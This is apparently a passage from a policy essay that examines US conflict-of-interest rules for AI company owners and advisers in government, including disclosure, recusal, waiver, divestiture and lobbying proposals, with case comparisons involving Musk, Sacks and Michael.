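Competition limits the power of AI owners today. When Grok began praising Hitler, its users could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini. Persuasive chatbots that promote opposing views may also cancel out each other's influence, as campaign ads often do. Competition would protect people much less if one company got far ahead, or if the leading owners wanted the same thing, as they might on AI taxes or regulation.

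Governments can also coerce AI companies. Trump cut Anthropic off from federal business until a court intervened, and in June 2026 Fortune reported that the White House had shut down the company's Mythos model after a warning from Amazon. A company that depends on the state for permits, contracts and export licenses is poorly placed to take over the state. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI companies are already more powerful than governments, but a much weaker answer to concerns about an owner in office, who would help decide whom the government coerces.

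People have had similar fears about oil, arms and newspapers. William Randolph Hearst owned a chain of newspapers when he entered Congress in 1903, and he used them to promote his own career. He then lost two elections for mayor of New York and one for governor. His losses are a good reason to doubt that an owner with a powerful new medium will be unstoppable. But governments did respond to some of those fears with rules for particular industries. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, for example, may not own shares in any bank. Congress could justify that rule by the board's unusual power over banks, without believing that banks could overthrow the government. The same reasoning could support stricter limits for officials who oversee AI, even if the third premise is wrong.

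Stricter limits could leave officials knowing less about the technology and could also protect people who already have power. Politicians might write a rule that kept out a rival who had founded an AI company but spared the donors they rely on. Large companies with lobbyists and former officials on staff would lose little from a ban on owners, but a startup whose founder is its only expert could have no one to speak for it in Washington. A rule that applied only to the largest owners would avoid some of these problems, as long as neither the president nor the companies could decide which owners it covered.

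### A government that controls the companies

A president who controlled the leading AI companies could abuse them without an owner's help. He would already have the army, the police and the tax records, and AI could reduce the number of people he needed to use them. *AI-Enabled Coups* takes this danger as seriously as the threat from company executives, and advises governments not to put all advanced AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

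On this view, it is useful for AI companies to have owners who are independent of the government. Because the government did not own Anthropic, the company could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Rules that made AI owners more dependent on the president's goodwill could do more harm than good.

The two worries are compatible. Both are about the same people controlling the most capable AI and the power of the state, as an owner in high office would. The argument is therefore strongest for posts with authority over the military, the police or AI regulation. It is much weaker for an owner who is one of hundreds of legislators, and weaker still for an owner who only gives advice.

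The first premise is partly supported. A few people control the leading systems, but the government can still replace any one supplier. The second is well supported today, and the fourth accurately describes American conflict-of-interest law. The third is a forecast. Without it, AI owners differ from other powerful owners only in degree, mainly because they need little help to change what millions of people read.

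## Proposed rules and what each would change

Few of the proposed rules mention AI. Members of Congress drafted most of them in response to Musk's work at DOGE, President Trump's businesses or lawmakers' share trading, but the rules would also apply to people from AI companies. The bills now before Congress expire when its term ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

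### Fuller disclosure

Senator Ben Ray Luján's bill, the *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025* (S. 1196; U.S. Congress, 2025), would require agencies to publish the financial reports of senior part-time officials who do not sit on advisory committees. It would also create a public database of their names, jobs, pay and dates of service. The bill was still in a Senate committee in August 2026, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation.

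Luján's bill would have agencies publish whatever report the official had filed, which for most part-timers is the confidential one without asset values. Readers could have learned that Sacks had a stake in BitGo but not whether it was worth $20,000 or $20 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren's broader bill, S. 1491, avoids this problem by making such officials file the public report (U.S. Congress, *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025*, 2025). A bill described by the Office of Representative Larson would require a public report from any federal employee who owns, controls or runs a government contractor. That would cover Musk but probably not an investor like Sacks, who holds small stakes in many companies.

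Some executives influence policy without holding a government post. Representative Jamie Raskin's bill, the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2026), would require the White House to publish a list of its visitors every 90 days, including whom they met and why. This would help, but the entry for Zuckerberg's visit in September 2026 might have said only "state dinner," even though he reportedly used that evening to pitch the AI safety accord.

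### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make someone's advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each estimator received a suggested figure from an adviser who could examine the jar more closely. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate, and so did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and only some estimators learned about that conflict.

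| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, with the conflict kept secret | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, with the conflict disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not know about it. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

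Some later findings were more encouraging. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

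The coin experiment is a good reason not to rely on a disclosure that only the person receiving the advice will read. A president who knows that his AI adviser owns AI companies may still not know how much to discount the adviser's advice. Public reports also reach journalists and political opponents, who can check an official's conduct for months. Reporters could reconstruct Emil Michael's sale of his xAI shares because he had filed public reports. The 2014 result also suggests that disclosure works best before an appointment, while the person can still sell.

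### Published recusal lists

A recusal list would name the companies and subjects an official has to avoid and the person who will handle them instead. Neither Luján's bill nor Warren's requires one, which is a strange omission after Musk made a promise to recuse himself that no one could check.

*Nine Solutions for Political Corruption* (Weiner, Zdanys and Petry, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, proposes that Supreme Court justices publicly explain every recusal decision. Agencies could similarly publish a log of the matters an official stayed out of, except classified ones. Such a log would have shown whether Michael took part in the Pentagon's December 2025 agreement with xAI, which is the main open question in his case.

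Raskin's bill would make such lists longer. It would extend the criminal conflict-of-interest ban to the interests of any organization an official had worked for in the previous four years, while the impartiality rule covers one year. Scott Kupor would therefore have to avoid particular matters affecting Andreessen Horowitz's finances until July 2029, which would keep him out of much of the Super Intelligence Force's work on AI companies. The drafting needs attention because the bill lists "direct competitor" among the jobs the official might have held.

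### Limits on waivers

The White House only had to consult the Office of Government Ethics before granting Sacks's waivers. Warren's bill would require an official at that office to agree to any such waiver for a part-time government employee, and the government would have to post the waiver within 14 days.

The deadline would have made little difference to Sacks's crypto waiver. The White House counsel signed it on March 5, 2025, and CNBC reported on it nine days later, according to the footnotes to the Senate Banking Committee letter. The consent requirement could have mattered more, but Trump had removed the ethics office's director in February, and by May his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was also the office's acting director. A career lawyer at the office might have refused to sign, or Greer might have chosen someone who would agree. The bill also sets no dollar limit, so a $76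 million holding could still qualify if it was a small enough share of the owner's fortune.

Warren's bill would stop chairs and vice chairs of advisory committees from getting the easier waiver available to other members. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, so he would probably need the stricter waiver to work on its AI risk report. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang are ordinary members, so they could still get the easier one, although they have far more at stake in the report than Sacks does.

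### A narrower part-time category

About 97 percent of the roughly 40,000 special government employees sit on advisory committees, according to Warren and Stansbury (2025), in *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*. The other 1,200 or so include seasonal workers and technical experts as well as advisers like Musk and Sacks. Congress could therefore tighten the rules for powerful part-timers without affecting most scientific panels. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, who sponsored the House version, also give examples from Democratic administrations, including Anita Dunn, an adviser to President Biden who drew criticism for taking a low salary that may have spared her from public disclosure.

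Luján's bill would base the 130-day limit for special government employees on days actually served instead of an advance estimate. Someone who had served 130 days within any 365-day period would lose that status. Reading official papers for ten minutes would count as a day of service.

Warren's bill would apply the ordinary ethics rules after 60 days of service, except for those on outside pay and employment, which would apply after 130. It also contains a much stricter rule for people who own or lead a "large company." They could have no official contact with any agency that regulates the company, buys from it or has an enforcement case against it. A company counts as large if it meets any of these tests:

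- an average of more than $1 billion in market value or revenue over three years
- more than $100 million a year in federal contract revenue
- monopoly power over a significant share of its market

This rule would have made Musk's job at DOGE impossible, because Tesla and SpaceX deal with so many agencies. It probably would not have stopped Sacks, because Craft Ventures is an investment firm with far less than $1 billion in revenue, and he did not run the larger companies it had invested in. The Office of Government Ethics would have to decide how large a stake counts as ownership. A private AI startup could also fall outside the rule, because it has no market price and may earn very little even if it is worth $50 billion.

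The bill would also apply the criminal ban to narrow parts of broad policies, such as one chapter of a national AI strategy that affected a part-time official's company. But the new provision covers only the interests of an organization where the official holds a position, so someone who had quit the company and kept $2 billion of its shares could still work on that chapter.

Public Citizen's *Letter of Support for Special Government Employee Ethics Enforcement & Reform Act* (2025) endorsed the bill. All 12 of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats. Congress.wiki records no progress after April 2025, and PolicySoup's *SEER Act of 2025* lists the House version, H.R. 2894, as still in committee.

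### Selling before taking up AI duties

In *Reforming executive branch ethics*, the watchdog group CREW calls on Congress to make the highest-level appointees in the executive branch sell their financial interests and move the money into public index funds, Treasury bonds or cash equivalents. A narrower version for AI would cover only officials with authority over AI policy or contracts, and only their AI investments. These officials would have to sell before using that authority, whereas Michael sold afterward.

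Congress has paid more attention to trading than to ownership. In July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act, which would stop members and their families from buying publicly traded shares (CBS News, *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress*, 2026). The bill excludes the president and his officials, and the Senate was unlikely to take it up (Rice, *Stock Trading Restriction Bill Passed by House Despite Democrats’ Objections*, 2026).

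House Republicans pulled another narrow bill in early December, after some of their members agreed with Democrats that it was too weak. They then planned a vote on a version that would also cover the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. It would ban stock purchases and require seven days' notice before a sale, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president* (2026).

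These bills would barely affect a founder who won an election. The main complaint in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* (Griffiths, 2026) about the Republican proposal is that lawmakers could keep the stocks they already owned. Zuckerberg could enter the Senate with all his Meta shares and comply by never buying more. *Restoring Faith in Government*, the agenda of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, would ban officials and political appointees from trading individual stocks and bonds but wouldn't make them sell what they own. The Brennan Center would go further by requiring members of Congress to hold assets such as broad mutual funds or use a blind trust. Presidents would have to sell assets that create significant conflicts because, the center reasons, they often can't hand important decisions to someone else.

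A part-time official who is forced to sell assets cannot defer capital gains tax on the sale, and Warren's bill would not change that. Congress could fix this by letting part-time officials get certificates of divestiture. The government would collect the tax later or not at all, but that would be a small cost for removing the conflict of interest.

The other drawback is that some people, particularly founders, would refuse the job. If the duty applied only to officials with real power over AI, the government could still consult everyone else.

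### Barring owners and executives

None of these bills bars AI company owners as such, though Warren's rule on large companies comes closest. In February 2025 Representative Mark Pocan proposed a different way to make people choose between government service and their business interests. His bill would make agencies terminate any contract held by a special government employee (Office of Congressman Mark Pocan, *Pocan to Introduce ELON MUSK Act to Ban Federal Government Contracts*, 2025).

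If Pocan's plan covered SpaceX, Musk would have had to choose between DOGE and most of the company's government business. Choosing DOGE would have deprived NASA and the Pentagon of their main launch provider. But the plan might not cover SpaceX. Pocan compared it to the existing ban on contracts with members of Congress, which exempts contracts that a corporation makes for its own general benefit. A bill with the same exemption would not affect SpaceX's contracts. Raskin's bill would extend the congressional ban to the president, the vice president and the cabinet and keep the exemption.

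The Constitution treats elected and appointed offices differently. It sets the qualifications for Congress, such as age, citizenship and residence, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 and 1995 that neither Congress nor the states can add to them. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that barred AI company owners from running for Congress, and the same reasoning would probably protect candidates for president. A law requiring winners to sell their company stakes is easier to defend, because it regulates conduct in office, but no court has settled whether Congress could apply such a law to a president.

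Congress has more freedom to set rules for the offices it creates. For example, it bars Federal Reserve governors from owning bank shares. Its power over people who only advise the president is less certain. In 1989 the Supreme Court interpreted the advisory committee law narrowly, partly to avoid deciding whether Congress could regulate whom a president consults about choosing judges.

### Waiting periods after leaving office

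On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded a Biden order that, among other things, banned people from moving between lobbying and executive branch jobs for two years, according to Fortune (2025). Narrower limits have support from both parties. In April 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the CLEAR Path Act (S. 2132), which would ban former senior officials from lobbying for certain foreign countries (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, *Whitehouse-Cornyn Bill to Mitigate Foreign Influence on U.S. Policymaking Passes Senate*, 2026). The bill would not stop anyone from going to work for an American AI company.

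A ban on lobbying also would not have kept Dean Ball from becoming a strategist at OpenAI. A ban on taking any job in the industry would have, but it would discourage engineers from taking one- or two-year government jobs. Those engineers are among the people the government most needs, and they usually have far less power over policy than a senior adviser.

### Who the rules would have affected

The table applies the proposals to six cases. "Yes" means the rule would probably have changed what the person owned, what he worked on or what outsiders could check. The sale requirement and the bar on owners are assumed to cover advisers as well as officials.

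| Rule | Musk at DOGE | Sacks | Michael | Zuckerberg on the science council | An elected owner | A super PAC donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public financial reports for senior part-timers | A little | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Published recusal lists | Yes | A little | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ethics office must agree to waivers | No | Maybe | No | No | No | No |
| Warren's other limits on part-timers | Yes | Maybe | No | No | No | No |
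| Sale of AI assets before AI duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Bar on owners and executives of frontier AI companies | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two-year lobbying ban after leaving | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The bar on owners would not have covered Sacks or Michael, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. Neither ran a frontier AI company or owned a large part of one. Michael's xAI shares were worth millions of dollars but were a tiny fraction of the company. A requirement to sell would have covered both men.

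Tougher waiver rules would not have affected Musk, because the White House relied on recusal and never announced a waiver for him. Public reports of holdings would have added little about Musk, whose main holdings were already well known, but they would have let outsiders check the White House's claims about Sacks. Recusal lists would be less useful in Sacks's case, because his waivers let him take part in matters he would otherwise have had to avoid.

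A lobbying ban would have changed none of these cases, because it is aimed at people who move to a new employer. Musk returned to companies he already owned, Sacks had never left his firm, and Michael is still in office.

None of these rules would affect super PAC donors who hold no office. A separate Brennan Center proposal would strictly limit political gifts, including gifts to super PACs, from companies with federal contracts worth more than $1 million and from their top executives and major shareholders. OpenAI and xAI have Pentagon contracts, so this could cap donations by Greg Brockman and Musk. Courts have upheld limits on contractors' gifts to candidates, but a limit on their executives' gifts to independent groups would be much harder to defend against a free-speech challenge.

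### Who would enforce them

Public Citizen considered weak enforcement the biggest obstacle to holding Musk to the ethics rules. New rules could fail for the same reason. Warren's ban on contact with agencies, the toughest part of her bill, has no penalty of its own. It also covers only communication in an "official capacity," so Musk could argue that his posts on X did not count.

Only the Justice Department can prosecute violations of the criminal ban, and it generally has five years to bring charges. A new administration in 2029 could therefore still prosecute an official for conduct in late 2025, unless Trump had pardoned him. The director of the Office of Government Ethics has a five-year term but no legal protection against dismissal. According to Warren's letter to the office, the director Trump removed in 2025 was the first Senate-confirmed director any president had fired.

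The Brennan Center proposes a stronger ethics agency that could issue binding rules and seek civil penalties, while the Justice Department would keep criminal cases. The agency would send its budget requests straight to Congress. The president could remove its leaders early only after sending Congress a detailed written explanation. This requirement is more likely to survive in court than a ban on dismissal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop a president from firing the single head of the consumer finance bureau at will. However, a determined president could still dismiss the agency's leaders by writing the explanation. Raskin's bill would add an inspector general for the president's executive office, where Musk and Sacks worked.

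Outsiders can rarely sue over a conflict of interest. The main exception is a company that loses a government contract, though it will still struggle to win its case. Oracle challenged a Pentagon cloud competition partly because officials with ties to Amazon had worked on it. In 2020 an appeals court rejected the challenge because it accepted the Pentagon's finding that the officials' involvement had not tainted the process.

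### What the new Congress can do

More than half of voters in November 2026 called government corruption crucial to their vote for Congress, according to a survey cited by the Associated Press. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Representative Joe Neguse wants them to make ending corruption a top priority (Majority Democrats and Neguse, 2026, *Democrats Have a Chance to Clean Up Washington. We Can’t Waste It*). Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has promised quick action on a trading ban that covers the executive branch.

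Democrats will control which bills get a vote, but Trump can veto them until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support for any new law on White House advisers. Such a law may be possible, since Trump agreed in September 2026 to much of an ethics proposal attached to a cryptocurrency bill, according to Republican senators who spoke to ABC News (*Trump agrees to new bipartisan ethics provision in massive crypto bill*, 2026).

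Some steps do not need the president's signature. *The Clean House Compact* (Bonica and Grumbach, 2026) proposes four reforms that House Democrats could adopt without a law or any Republican votes. House rules can bind an AI owner who wins a House seat, but not a presidential adviser. Committees can subpoena recusal records and waivers, although the White House may fight the subpoenas in court. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees until they sell their AI shares. That would work for jobs like Emil Michael's, but not for jobs like Musk's or Sacks's, which did not need confirmation.

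### Rules companies could adopt

Most of these proposals don't cover an owner's voting control of an AI company. The company's charter could require an independent trustee to cast a founder's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' while he holds public office. Suppose he has 60 percent of the votes, and the other shareholders back a merger by 70 to 30. The trustee would split his votes 70 to 30 as well, so they would not affect the result. He would get his votes back on leaving office. While in office he would still own the shares, so he would need to sell them or stay out of decisions that affected their value.

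The company could also stop paying an owner who holds office and forbid him to direct its staff. An AI company has a further reason to forbid this, because he might want to change what its chatbot tells the public. The company could require independent directors to approve changes to how its models handle political topics and let an outside auditor check the records.

Founders who control their companies have little reason to accept these rules voluntarily, and other shareholders can't outvote them. The government has more leverage before an appointment than after it. A president could appoint founders only if they agree to transfer their shareholder votes, and the Senate could set the same condition for posts it confirms.
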